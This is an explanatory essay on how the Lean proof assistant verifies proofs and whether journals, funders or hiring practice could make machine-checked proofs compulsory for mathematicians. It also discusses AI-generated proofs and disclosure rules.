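# Could proof assistants such as Lean become compulsory for mathematicians? Dependence and loss of skill

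## How a proof assistant checks a proof

A proof assistant is a computer program that checks mathematical proofs. A person or an AI system writes definitions, theorems and proofs in the program's formal language, and the program checks every step and accepts or rejects the proof. Most mathematicians who use a proof assistant use Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013. Version 0.1 came out in June 2014, according to Lean's reference manual.

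For years, proof assistants were too slow to use to matter to most mathematicians. As late as 2021, even an enthusiast such as Massot saw no hope, in *Why formalize mathematics?*, that journals would soon ask for a formal proof with every paper, because writing one took too long and too little basic mathematics had been formalized. Since 2025, AI systems have written formal proofs in bulk, so it is now a practical question whether a checked proof, meaning one that a proof assistant has accepted, could become a condition of working as a mathematician. Journals or funders might require one, or mathematicians might stop reading unchecked work without any formal rule. Either way, mathematicians could come to depend on software that few of them can inspect, and could lose skills they now use every day. How serious this is depends partly on what the program does when it accepts a proof and what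 it leaves to the reader.

### Proofs for people and proofs for programs

An ordinary proof is written to convince readers who know the subject. For example, *Lesson Three* (2012), a Bates College handout for students, proves that the sum of two even integers is even. It defines an integer as even if it is twice some integer. Let m and n be even, so that m = 2j and n = 2k for some integers j and k. Then m + n = 2j + 2k = 2(j + k). Since j + k is an integer, m + n is even.

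That convinces anyone who knows school algebra. The handout does not cite the distributive law, which turns 2j + 2k into 2(j + k), because no reader needs the reminder. Research papers omit far more. A writer has to choose how much background to assume and how much detail to give, and Massot thinks any choice can suit only one reader at one moment. Nobody could read a proof that gave every detail.

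A formal proof spells out every step, and each step applies a rule from a fixed list. A checker only has to test whether each rule fits, so it needs no knowledge of the subject. Logicians knew early in the twentieth century that mathematics could in principle be written this way. As Avigad (2023) recounts in *Mathematics and the formal turn*, Ernst Zermelo published axioms for set theory in 1908, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica* followed within a few years, and in 1931 Kurt Gödel opened a paper by observing that these systems covered all the methods of proof then in use. Writing formal proofs of substantial theorems became practical only with computers.

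How much the ordinary style leaves out shows up when somebody converts it. Coretto (2026), in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, rewrote five classical results of statistics in Lean. Statisticians like to say that a result holds "under the usual regularity conditions", and Lean has no equivalent of the phrase: whoever uses a lemma must name it and prove each of its hypotheses. The dominated convergence theorem, which lets one swap a limit and an integral, takes up half a sentence in a paper. In Lean the user must supply four things:

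- a proof that each function in the sequence is measurable;
- a single bounding function, with a proof that its integral is finite;
- a proof that it bounds every function in the sequence almost everywhere;
- a proof that the sequence converges almost everywhere.

Coretto counted 32 conditions with mathematical content across the five results. Of these, 22 appear in the published sources and nine are assumed there without being stated. The last was a gap, because the usual argument applies a law of large numbers that does not quite cover the case. Statisticians had long known how to repair it, and nobody had doubted the theorem. Coretto picked the five cases to illustrate the mechanism, so the proportions do not describe statistics at large.

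### A theorem in Lean

Here is the theorem about even integers in Lean, simplified from an example in an introduction by ZIB (2024), a research institute in Berlin.

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem sum_of_evens (m n : ℤ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨j, hj⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hn
  use j + k
  rw [hj, hk]
  ring
```

The first line loads Mathlib, the shared library of definitions and theorems. Everything from `theorem` to `:=` is the formal statement. It names the theorem, declares that m and n are integers (ℤ), and lists the hypotheses that m is even (`hm`) and that n is even (`hn`). The conclusion, that m + n is even, comes after the last colon before `:=`.

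The word `by` opens the proof, and each of the five lines below it is a tactic, a command that carries out one step. An even integer is twice some integer, so the first `obtain` takes the hypothesis that m is even, names that integer j, and labels the equation m = j + j as `hj`. The next line does the same for n, using k. Then `use j + k` supplies j + k as the integer whose double is m + n. The `rw` line replaces m with j + j and n with k + k, which leaves the equation (j + j) + (k + k) = (j + k) + (j + k), and `ring` proves it using the ordinary laws of algebra.

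As the user types, the editor displays the objects, assumptions and remaining goal at that point in the proof. After the second `obtain`, for instance, it lists four integers and two equations, with "m + n is even" as the goal. Massot values this display more than almost anything else in the system, because a printed proof could not repeat such a list at every step.

Mathlib defines an even number as r + r, whereas the handout uses 2j. Lean's official textbook uses 2 × b and defines evenness only for natural numbers. All three definitions give the expected numbers, but a theorem about one can be used for another only after somebody has proved that the two agree.

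Lean accepts a statement without a proof if the user types `sorry` where the proof should go, but it gives a warning and records the gap for every later theorem that relies on the statement. Newcomers can confuse stating a theorem with proving it. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), the public record of Lean's online forum, one user had posted Lean code described as a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, replied that the code only stated something that the user believed implied the conjecture. He pointed out that anyone can state in Lean that 2 + 2 = 5, but that doesn't prove it.

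### From typed code to verdict

The five tactic lines are instructions for building a proof object, a single, often very long expression that spells out the whole argument in a much smaller language. Lean finally checks this object, not the tactic lines.

Lean processes a proof in stages, according to its reference manual. A parser first turns the typed characters into a structured tree. The elaborator then expands abbreviations, fills in whatever the user left implicit (for instance, that the plus sign in the example means addition of integers) and runs the tactics. The result is an expression in Lean's core language. For proofs, the last stage is the kernel, a small program that checks whether the expression is valid.

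Lean, like several other systems, treats a statement as a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of object, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof of "there is a number with property P" is a pair consisting of the number and a proof that it has the property. The proof object for the even-number theorem is therefore a function that takes two integers and a proof that each is even, and returns a proof that their sum is even. The returned proof is a pair consisting of the number j + k and a proof of the equation.

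The kernel works out the type of the proof object from its parts and compares it with the formal statement. If the two match, the proof is valid. The most common step is applying a function to an argument. Suppose an object t proves that "less than" is transitive, meaning that for all x, y and z, if x < y and y < z, then x < z. Applying t to three particular numbers a, b and c gives an object of type "if a < b and b < c, then a < c". Applying that object to a proof of a < b, and then to a proof of b < c, gives a proof of a < c. If the user had supplied the proof of b < c where the proof of a < b was expected, the types would not have matched and the kernel would have rejected the whole object. A research proof contains an enormous number of such steps, none of them harder to check than these.

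The kernel sometimes has to calculate to compare two expressions. It accepts 2 + 3 = 5 because both sides reduce to the same number. Coretto mentions an odd consequence for two equations that nobody would distinguish on paper. For a natural number n, the kernel confirms n + 0 = n at once because it is true by the definition of addition, but 0 + n = n needs a proof by induction.

The kernel contains very little mathematics, and has no real numbers or geometry. People have built those in libraries, from definitions and theorems that the kernel has also checked. All of Mathlib depends on three axioms beyond the rules of the core language.

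### What one still has to trust

The kernel checks the finished object, regardless of how it was produced. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checkers, treats tactics as untrusted code. A tactic can be arbitrarily complicated and buggy, because a mistake in it produces at worst an object that the kernel rejects. Logicians call this design the de Bruijn criterion, after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn. Brown University's course CS1715 describes the kernel's algorithm as slow, simple and reliable. Lean records a result as established only after the kernel accepts it.

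The same reasoning applies to a proof's author. An AI system can be useful here even if most of its attempts are wrong. When the kernel rejects a proof, the system receives the error message and tries again, at a rate no person could match. If an attempt passes, a reader who wants to know whether the theorem holds need not ask whether an AI system or a Fields medallist wrote the proof.

No researcher can verify every result that new work relies on, so without such a check, mathematicians trust authors they know and journals they respect. *From Trust to Verification*, the Simons Foundation's overview of Lean, calls this a "trust bottleneck." Lean users still need some trust, but in different things. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, they trust that Lean's logic is consistent, that the kernel implements it correctly, and that the computer and its operating system work. They also trust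 the parser and the elaborator, unless they export the proof object and run it through a separate checker. Kernels have had faults, but programmers have written independent versions in Rust and in Lean itself for cross-checking.

According to Coretto, the kernel certifies only that a conclusion follows from its hypotheses. Even a better kernel could not certify that the formal statement means what its author intended, or that the theorem deserves attention. A theorem with one hypothesis too many still passes the check. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, quoted by the Simons Foundation, observes that Lean will also certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

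### Mathlib

Lean by itself defines the natural numbers but not the primes. *Capturing properties of planar diagrams in Lean proof assistant software* (2025) explains that the definition of a prime is in the Mathlib library, as is the theorem that 2 is prime. Almost anything else a mathematician would want to state also needs definitions that Lean by itself lacks. Avigad notes that before anyone can formalize a new result, someone must have formalized everything it depends on, from arithmetic up through graduate courses.

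New proofs build on Mathlib for that reason, and also because shared definitions let theorems fit together. When Coretto uses dominated convergence, the conclusion is about the integral as Mathlib defines it. A statistician who wrote their own definition of the integral would first have to prove that it agrees with Mathlib's, and repeat this for every other definition that differed, which is work few people want.

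Volunteers began Mathlib in 2017, and van Doorn (2025) announced in a forum post that it had passed two million lines on October 28, 2025. Buzzard replied that he had heard over 300,000 of those lines were blank. Rothgang counts 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them automatically generated, from 770 contributors in the slides *Introduction to Mathlib*. Sixty people review new material, and 28 of them can accept it.

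The review is compulsory even though the kernel has already checked every theorem, because the kernel does not check whether a definition is the right one, whether a theorem is general enough to be useful, or whether a new file repeats an old one. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025), written by people who help to run the library, describes how much work it takes to keep it coherent. Contributors constantly rename, generalize and reorganize its contents, so code that works with one version of Mathlib may fail with the next. Projects therefore usually specify the exact version they use.

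*TheoremGraph* (2026) maps 25 Lean libraries. Mathlib supplies 351,397 of their 388,105 declarations, or 90.5%, and most of the other 24 libraries' dependencies are on Mathlib.

### Formalization by people and by AI

Formalizing a theorem means rewriting its definitions, statement and proof in a proof assistant's language. Until recently, people did this by hand, which was slow even for experts. In autoformalization, an AI system does the rewriting.

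In autoformalization, the kernel rejects a proof that the AI system has translated badly, but it accepts a valid proof of a badly translated statement. A human reader therefore needs to check the statement and any new definitions it uses, which are normally a small fraction of the text.

The fraction matters because the text has become very large. In June 2026 Boris Alexeev, who works at OpenAI, announced that he had steered one of the company's models to a complete formalization of the counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture in geometry. The model had written 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks, about half of what Mathlib's contributors had accumulated in nine years. Mathlib's 28 maintainers could not review output at that speed, and other arrangements have begun to appear, such as Lean Pool, an archive for formal proofs outside Mathlib's scope. According to Reservoir's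 *Lean Pool* page, in the public index of Lean packages, the archive holds 129 projects and about 900,000 lines, and relies on automatic style checks and assessment by a language model where Mathlib relies on people. *Lean Pool* (2026) lists proofs of Gödel's incompleteness theorems and of a recent result in additive combinatorics, the study of sums of sets of numbers.

### Where the systems come from

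Proof assistants are more than forty years older than Lean. De Bruijn began thinking about a program to check proofs around 1967, and his language Automath was the first such system that worked, as Geuvers and Nederpelt (2022) relate in *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath*. By 1977 his colleague L. S. van Benthem Jutting had entered the whole of Edmund Landau's textbook on the foundations of analysis, according to *Computer theorem proving in math*. Several other groups started at about the same time as de Bruijn, mostly without much contact.

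Four of the systems that grew out of those years, besides Lean, still have large followings:

- Mizar, which Andrzej Trybulec and co-workers have developed since around 1970, takes input that resembles ordinary mathematical prose, and its library runs to 3.7 million lines.
- Isabelle, from Cambridge and Munich, has powerful automation and an archive of 4.8 million lines, about half of it on the verification of algorithms.
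- HOL Light belongs to a family of systems that descend from Robin Milner's work of the early 1970s, in which a program can produce an object of type "theorem" only by applying the rules of the logic.
- Rocq, known until recently as Coq, uses proof objects much as Lean does, and mathematicians have used it to check the four colour theorem, which holds that four colours suffice for any map.

Lean came later than all of these. De Moura and his collaborators gave it a slightly modified version of Coq's type theory and, according to Geuvers and Nederpelt, specifically aimed to interest mathematicians in formalizing their proofs.

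## What "compulsory" could mean, and the rules in force

Checked proofs could become compulsory by rule, through a written condition, or in practice, if mathematicians stopped trusting, funding or hiring for work that came without them. People easily confuse the two. In a discussion of AI-assisted formalization on a category theory forum (Capucci and Baez, 2025), Matteo Capucci expected that mathematicians would soon regard it as a gold standard for publication, "if not a necessary requirement", two outcomes that would affect a working mathematician very differently. John Baez replied that he had no plans to formalize anything and that, being retired, he was safe even in the "dystopian scenario" of a requirement.

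### One paper under five regimes

Suppose a doctoral student who has never used Lean writes a correct 60-page paper without help from AI. The paper relies on a dozen published theorems, three of which are missing from Mathlib.

In the first case, journals only encourage computer-checked proofs. The student uploads a PDF and a referee reads it, as now. Authors who attach a Lean proof may hear back sooner, because their referees can concentrate on whether the formal statement is right and the theorem is interesting. The student may wait longer but faces no other disadvantage.

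A rule could instead cover only one class of papers, such as those with AI-written proofs. The student's paper would fall outside it if the editor accepted the student's word that no AI was involved. But if a language model had suggested the proof of one lemma and the student had rewritten it, somebody would have to decide whether the rule covered the lemma, the whole paper or neither.

If some journals required a checked proof from every author, the student could submit elsewhere. The rule would hardly matter if only two specialist journals adopted it. But if the three journals that hiring committees in the field look at first adopted it, the student would publish a correct theorem somewhere less prestigious and apply for jobs with a weaker record.

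Once all serious journals had the rule, the student could no longer avoid it by submitting elsewhere. The student could still post the paper on arXiv, the server where mathematicians share papers before peer review, and the university might still award the doctorate. To publish in a serious journal, however, the student would have to learn Lean, find a collaborator who knows it, or pay for an AI system to do the work. The last option already exists: *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions with which any mathematician who subscribes to a frontier AI model can verify their own results. The student would also have to formalize the three theorems missing from Mathlib, unless the journal let authors assume published results. Even if no journal had the rule, a funder could impose it through the conditions on the supervisor's grant. The paper was already correct, but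 formalizing it would let strangers rely on the theorem without reading 60 pages.

Lean could also become compulsory without a written rule, even while every journal's official policy only encourages its use. Suppose every journal still accepts the student's PDF for review. Two referees decline it because they have other papers waiting that Lean has already checked for correctness, and a third takes eighteen months. People who might have built on the theorem hold off. A hiring committee with 300 applications shortlists candidates whose results it doesn't have to take on trust. No rejection letter mentions Lean, so the student has nothing to appeal against. A written rule might be easier on the student, because it has a starting date and can include exemptions.

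### What journals, societies and arXiv ask for

In late 2026 the student could submit the paper without Lean. No published policy of the *Annals of Mathematics*, the London Mathematical Society's journals, arXiv, the American Mathematical Society or the International Mathematical Union requires a computer-checked proof, and no research funder appears to require one. The new rules are about disclosing the use of AI.

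The Annals of Mathematics' *Submission Guidelines* require every manuscript to include an AI use declaration. Authors should describe any idea or proof that an AI tool contributed and say where it appears in the paper. They must be human and take full responsibility for correctness. The London Mathematical Society's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the declaration to software that authors use to construct or verify proofs. An author who checks a theorem in Lean therefore has to declare it, but the rule does not require anyone to use Lean.

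The same policy makes it misconduct for a referee to upload a manuscript to an AI tool in any format, so a referee who doubted a lemma could not ask an AI system to formalize it. If the Society's journals ever wanted checked proofs for large numbers of papers, authors would have to supply them.

Other publishers are moving the same way on disclosure. *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) reports that Springer told the editorial board on which De Bie serves that it plans to require an AI statement with every new paper before 2027. ArXiv can suspend authors for a year if their papers contain unchecked language-model output, according to the CERN Courier (2026). Its moderators don't use proof assistants for this, but look for incontrovertible signs that nobody read the text, such as references to papers that don't exist or an instruction that the model left behind.

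Journals also have older rules for computer-assisted proofs, in which a program, not necessarily a proof assistant, carries out a calculation too long to do by hand. The American Mathematical Society's *Guidelines for the Submission, Refereeing and Publication of Computer-Assisted Proofs* (2017) call for enough detail for experts to validate the result, and leave each research community to decide its own standards. The London Mathematical Society's *Computer Aided Proofs* (2024) requires authors to supply well-commented code, which the journal may not verify line by line. Under a similar policy, the editors of the Annals of Mathematics examine how authors guarded against error, for instance by repeating calculations or bounding rounding errors, and the journal keeps the code on its website. These policies allow journals to publish theorems that depend on programs nobody has checked in full.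 Requiring a Lean proof from the doctoral student, whose argument a referee can read from start to finish, would be a sharp break from this practice.

Disclosure rules have been in force long enough to give some idea of how authors respond to a new requirement. De Bie opened every new paper in two arXiv categories, classical analysis and representation theory, during one week in September 2026. Of the 152 papers, 85 had no statement about AI. In another 53, or 35%, the authors reported using AI for the mathematics itself, a figure De Bie thinks is probably an underestimate. Only six had a statement that no AI was used. De Bie then wrote to the authors individually, and several promised to add a statement in their next revision. The papers were preprints, so many of the authors were not yet obliged to disclose AI use.

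The call for papers for SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms, required authors to disclose AI use. The rule did not help much, according to Kretschmer (2026), who describes serving on the programme committee in *On AI Disclosures*. Submissions ran about 50% above expectation, and at least 12 of the 42 papers in Kretschmer's pile were low-quality and heavily AI-written. Experts gave one of them good scores after reading its polished opening pages, without noticing that the later proofs had no substance. Authors who broke the disclosure rule rarely faced any penalty.

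A rule requiring Lean would be easier to enforce than a disclosure rule in one respect, because an editor can check a Lean file by running it. Such a rule would have caught the paper with the empty proofs if somebody had also compared the formal statements with the theorems in the text. A rule limited to AI-written papers would lose part of this advantage, since editors would need honest disclosures to know which papers it covered.

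### The Leiden Declaration

The most widely endorsed position on the subject is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). It grew out of a September 2025 workshop in Leiden of about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the workshop's organizers, Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues (2026), recall that some participants wanted a greater role for formal proofs in research and teaching and others wanted the opposite. The organizers expected automated proof-checking to change the standards of publication. They proposed a statement of ethical principles, which they did not intend to be binding.

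A smaller working group spent eight months on the Declaration's text. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist who took part, said in Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* that no other writing process had involved so much debate for such a short text. The group published it on 2 June 2026, and the International Mathematical Union, the umbrella body for the world's mathematical societies, has endorsed it, according to the Declaration's website.

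It recommends that individual mathematicians make their papers easier to review by disclosing their tools, giving precise references and "providing formal proofs where feasible and appropriate". The stated aim is to lighten the referee's work, particularly where AI has made a paper harder to review. The passage encourages authors, including the doctoral student, to provide formal proofs but does not oblige them to.

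The working group goes further in its advice to mathematical organizations and not-for-profit research funders. It wants them to hold results obtained by automated techniques to standards that address the risks of those techniques. These standards "might include" human descriptions of the central arguments, formal verification "when appropriate", comparison of theoretical with computational results, or outside review before submission. A society or funder that adopted the strictest reading could require a formally verified proof for a theorem found by AI, but the passage does not support requiring one from an author who worked without automated techniques.

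The Declaration also opens with a list of values, one of which is that mathematical arguments should be open to independent verification, and that in principle "no proprietary knowledge or equipment should be required to understand them". A Lean proof satisfies this fairly well, since Lean is free software and anyone can rerun the check, but the AI systems that make such a proof quick to write are mostly commercial products. A rule that drove every author to buy a subscription would not obviously breach this value, which concerns understanding arguments rather than producing them. But the working group separately warns that new incentives in hiring and funding could disadvantage researchers who lack access to the technology, or who refuse to use tools from companies whose values they reject.

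*After Leiden*, in the Canadian Mathematical Society's *CMS Notes*, interprets the Declaration as requiring that anyone be able to check a result without proprietary access. This goes slightly beyond the Declaration, which includes the point about proprietary equipment among its values but not in its recommendations to authors or journals.

### Recommendations to AI companies

After OpenAI announced that it had many new mathematical results without giving details, a group of mathematicians asked the mathematical community how to release such results responsibly. More than 600 people replied. The group drew on the replies for *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, published on 29 September 2026, which reports that a clear plurality of respondents supported its recommendations. The group also asked companies whose models produce new theorems to stop testing advanced problems on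 models that outside researchers cannot use.

The recommendations depend on whether a human understands the result. If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, the usual customs of posting a preprint, submitting to a journal and giving talks apply. If nobody understands it yet, the company should formalize the proof "as far as possible". It should supply the files that Lean users expect, including a separate copy of the formal statement, so that a program can confirm that the proof establishes exactly that statement. If formalizing would cause unacceptable delay, the company should say how much it has formalized, for example everything except standard results that the community already accepts.

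This line differs from the one in the Leiden Declaration. Suppose an AI model found the main lemma in the student's paper, and the student then worked through the proof until every step was clear. The September group would treat the paper like any other and would not require Lean. Under the Leiden recommendation, a society could still insist on formal verification because an automated technique produced the lemma. The *Annals* would require the student to describe the lemma and say where it was. Anyone drafting a compulsory rule for one class of papers would have to choose between these tests, which would apply to different people.

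### Journals for formal proofs, and papers that come with one

A few journals specialize in formalization. *Formalized Mathematics* publishes proofs written in Mizar, and asks authors whose contributions differed considerably to say, for example, who devised the proof and who formalized it. The *Annals of Formalized Mathematics*, which accepts work in any proof assistant, opened in April 2024 and published its first issue in July 2025. Filippo Nuccio founded it with Robert Lewis of Brown University. In an interview for CNRS, the French national research organization, Nuccio said they started the journal because formalizers had mostly published in computer science conference proceedings, which mathematicians rank below journals, and because computer science editors cared more about the software than about the mathematics.

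Its founders at first wanted code to accompany every article. They found that many submissions described contributions to large shared projects, where it is hard to tell which lines belong to which paper, and they accepted that. A general journal that made Lean files compulsory would have the same problem whenever an author's proof was spread over a shared library.

Ordinary journals have also begun to accept papers that come with a checked proof, although nobody required the authors to supply one. AxiomProver, a system from the American start-up Axiom Math, translates a problem into Lean and searches for a proof. Mathematicians then write a conventional article around the result. By May 2026 five journals had accepted such papers, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), and eight more papers were on arXiv.

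Some of these formal proofs assume earlier results. Axiom Math's *Selected publications* notes that the Lean version of a proof about card shuffling assumes results from the existing literature, and it lists a result extending the Rogers–Ramanujan identities of number theory as conditional on two published theorems. In such cases the kernel has confirmed that the new theorem holds if the older ones do. A rule that allowed this would be much easier for the doctoral student to meet, since the student could assume the three theorems missing from Mathlib, but any mistake in those theorems would go undetected.

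### Pressure without a rule

No rule in force requires mathematicians to use proof assistants, but they could become compulsory in practice, and there are early signs of pressure in that direction. Scientific American reports that journal editors already receive more AI proofs than they can vet. This gives editors a reason to favour machine-checked papers. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, noticed that hobbyists and cranks had started to use Lean to show that their proofs were correct, and that established mathematicians valued it most when they worked outside their own field. In both cases the author lacks the reputation that would normally persuade readers to trust an ordinary proof. If the pressure follows that pattern, it will affect unknown doctoral students well before famous professors.

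Hiring committees could add to the pressure to use Lean. In October 2026, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss how the profession should adapt to AI. They recommended, in Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), that formal proof should "supplement" existing practice and that mathematicians should keep open ways of contributing that do not depend on AI tools. They also want hiring and promotion committees to give credit for formalization, alongside exposition, new conjectures and much else. This policy would only encourage formalization, but because there are far more applicants than posts, credit for one candidate's Lean proof would count against a candidate who has none.

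We can only guess how strong any of this pressure is, because nobody seems to have measured whether referees answer faster, or committees decide differently, when a paper comes with a Lean proof.

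## The case for requiring checked proofs from everyone

A rule for every author would force a doctoral student to formalize a paper that was already correct, so its supporters have to show what mathematics as a whole would gain. They argue that published proofs contain errors, that referees cannot check every line of a long paper but a proof assistant can, and that formalizing a proof is taking less work. They conclude that journals should make a checked proof a condition of publication, and they expect mathematicians to come to see it as part of ordinary rigour, as they did when standards were tightened in the past.

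The people who make this argument have mostly predicted that checked proofs will become standard, without proposing a rule to require them. The best known is Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, who died in 2017. In a 2013 lecture he told mathematicians that they would soon not consider a theorem proved until a computer had verified it. Asked whether all of them would end up working this way, he answered, "I can't see how else it will go", according to Scientific American's *Voevodsky's Mathematical Revolution*. He had come to this view because of mistakes in his field, including two he had made himself.

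### Errors that readers missed

*Univalent Foundations* (Voevodsky, 2014) starts with a groundbreaking 1986 paper by Spencer Bloch in motivic cohomology, a field that attaches algebraic invariants to shapes defined by polynomial equations. Soon after Bloch's paper appeared, Andrei Suslin found a mistake in the proof of Lemma 1.1, which left almost all of the paper's claims unsupported. The repair replaced one paragraph with 30 pages of difficult argument. It did not become public until 1993, and experts took many more years to accept it.

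Voevodsky and two colleagues avoided Bloch's lemma by relying on a paper he had written in 1992–93. Several groups of mathematicians studied that paper in seminars and used it in their work. In 1999–2000 he lectured on it while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma could not stand as stated. He found a weaker lemma that was enough for every application, and published the corrected argument in 2006.

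The other mistake lasted longer. In 1989 Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem about higher-dimensional generalizations of groups. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument that the theorem could not be true, but he could not identify the failed step in their proof. Readers therefore did not know whether the theorem or Simpson's argument was wrong, and Voevodsky believed the theorem until autumn 2013. He and Kapranov had proved all the difficult cases but never checked the simple one, where the theorem fails, as he explained in Nautilus (*In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used to Be*, 2015).

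Vladimir Voevodsky argued that other people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail when a trusted author writes it and it resembles arguments known to be correct. He thought the effect of this on his own research was just as bad. He estimated that a mathematician's work was 5 percent insight and 95 percent self-verification, or 19 hours of checking for each hour spent on an idea, and that more original ideas needed even more checking. He dropped a new theory that he had been enjoying because he could not be sure of avoiding mistakes in it and doubted that anyone else would catch them.

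Voevodsky also explained to Nautilus why careful individuals could not solve the problem by themselves. An author who works through every detail publishes later than a competitor who skips some. Other authors come to see the sparser papers as normal and leave out a little more, and students learn to write this way from their supervisors' proofs. He called this a "dissolution of standards". If he was right, merely encouraging formal proofs will do little, because the authors who skip details are the least likely to volunteer. A rule for everyone would remove the advantage of skipping them. Nobody has measured whether proofs have become sparser, so this part of the argument depends on his impression.

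It is also unclear how common serious errors are. Nautilus reports two among Voevodsky's roughly 60 papers, but one author's record in an unusually technical field does not give a rate for the whole literature, and people find errors only where they look. Aravind Asok, a mathematician at the University of Southern California, thinks the discussion has become too preoccupied with correctness. In a 2026 magazine article reposted by the forum user nymnympseudonym, he agrees that correctness matters but points out that plenty of mistakes have helped research mathematics move forward.

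The known cases give Asok some support. The false lemma had a substitute that served every purpose. Simpson's paper raised enough doubt that other researchers left the 1989 theorem alone, even though nobody confronted its authors. Bernstein (2025), in *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, mentions another case, in which Sébastien Gouëzel and Vladimir Shchur found a gap in a published geometry proof while trying to check it with Isabelle. They closed the gap, and the theorem was true. In her talk *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, Emily Riehl, a Johns Hopkins University mathematician who uses proof assistants herself, acknowledges famous mistakes and even published theorems that contradict each other, but adds that errors eventually come to light when a paper has enough readers. Voevodsky would reply that his 1993 paper had plenty of readers, who all missed the mistake for six years.

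Mathematicians lost years to these errors but only rarely lost a result that others depended on. *Univalent Foundations and Applied Mathematics* (Rodin, 2022) quotes a 2012 interview in which Voevodsky warned that papers would become too hard to check in detail and errors would start to accumulate. The lost years are a weaker argument for requiring checked proofs than that warning, but they still support it. For instance, a checked version of Simpson's counterexample would have settled in 1998 a question that stayed open for 15 years, though nobody could have written one easily at the time. Voevodsky spent much of his later career on new foundations for mathematics because he thought the existing ones could not directly express statements about the kind of objects in Simpson's counterexample.

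### What referees can check

Mathematics journals typically rely on a single referee, who knows who wrote the paper, to check that it is correct, according to *Hinging Prejudices and Stereotypes in Mathematics*. At top journals, senior mathematicians often give the editors a quick opinion before the full review starts. That review takes half a year or more for a typical proof, according to *Scientific American*. Under those conditions, a referee has good reason to trust a well-known author on the tedious parts, as Voevodsky described.

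The usual example of referees reaching their limit is Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the familiar stack of oranges. As Riehl recounts, twelve referees worked on the proof for four years and reported that they were 99% certain of it, but they could not check all the computer calculations. Hales then started a project to formalize the proof in Isabelle and HOL Light, which succeeded eleven years later. He told New Scientist that the technology cut referees out of verification and that their opinion about correctness "no longer matters". M-Phi's *Is the human referee becoming expendable in mathematics?* (2014) quotes this remark and finds it too optimistic.

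Anthony Bordg, a mathematician at Cambridge, thinks peer review may have broken down with the Hales case. In *A Replication Crisis in Mathematics?* he fears that mathematics could face something like the trouble in other sciences, where researchers who repeated published experiments often got different results. He thinks this would be a crisis of peer review more than of mathematics, and he sees proof assistants as a remedy. Scientific American's *Should Machines Replace Mathematicians?* connects his worry with Shinichi Mochizuki's 2012 proof of the ABC conjecture in number theory. Specialists held conferences about the proof for a decade and still disagreed on whether it was right. Under a universal rule, no journal could have published it until Mochizuki had produced a version that a computer accepted.

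But both cases are extreme. The Kepler proof came with about three gigabytes of computer files, and hardly any paper is as disputed as Mochizuki's. A patient referee could follow every page of the doctoral student's paper. Ordinary papers are hard to check because the work is slow, dull and unpaid. Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, is a better example of this problem. He had doubts about one of his own proofs, in a theory that study groups around the world were reading. As far as he knew, every group had stopped before reaching that proof. He asked Lean users for help, and they confirmed that it was right.

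According to the mathematician André Joyal in 2018, Voevodsky thought that if computers checked proofs, authors would submit each paper with its verification and referees would decide only whether the result was interesting. Joyal thought this would make the referee's job better in many ways and speed up publication. *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* (Lehalle, 2026) quotes Joyal's account. De Bruijn had said much the same as Voevodsky in 1991.

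Lehalle, an applied mathematician at the École Polytechnique, objects that a paper is more than a certificate that a proof is correct. Authors also use it to defend their choice of problem and to show which steps of an argument others could strengthen or reuse. He recalls that the referees of two of his own papers argued with him about whether to split one in two and which branch of mathematics the other should be written in, but raised no questions about the proofs. This shows that referees have plenty to do besides checking proofs, but it is also what one would expect if they were not checking them closely, so it does little to weaken Voevodsky's argument.

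It is less certain that checked proofs would make refereeing faster. In September, Riehl and her co-authors sent a journal an 87-page paper with a library of formal proofs that Agda, another proof assistant, had checked. They were still waiting for a referee's report when she gave her talk. One paper can't settle the question, but somebody still has to find the time to judge whether a result is interesting and to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim.

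### The argument from volume

Voevodsky worried about a literature written by people. Since then, AI systems have begun to produce proofs much faster than people can read them. The clearest example came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI put 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on the code-sharing site GitHub, with solutions or progress on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. With a different referee for each manuscript, journals would need 722 specialists to review what one company released in a day.

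The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on the same construction. The company also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting statements or clarifying assumptions, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载"停止与OpenAI合作"倡议* (2026). A group of professional mathematicians who campaign to protect their subject from AI called the release a display of power and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, reposted their statement.

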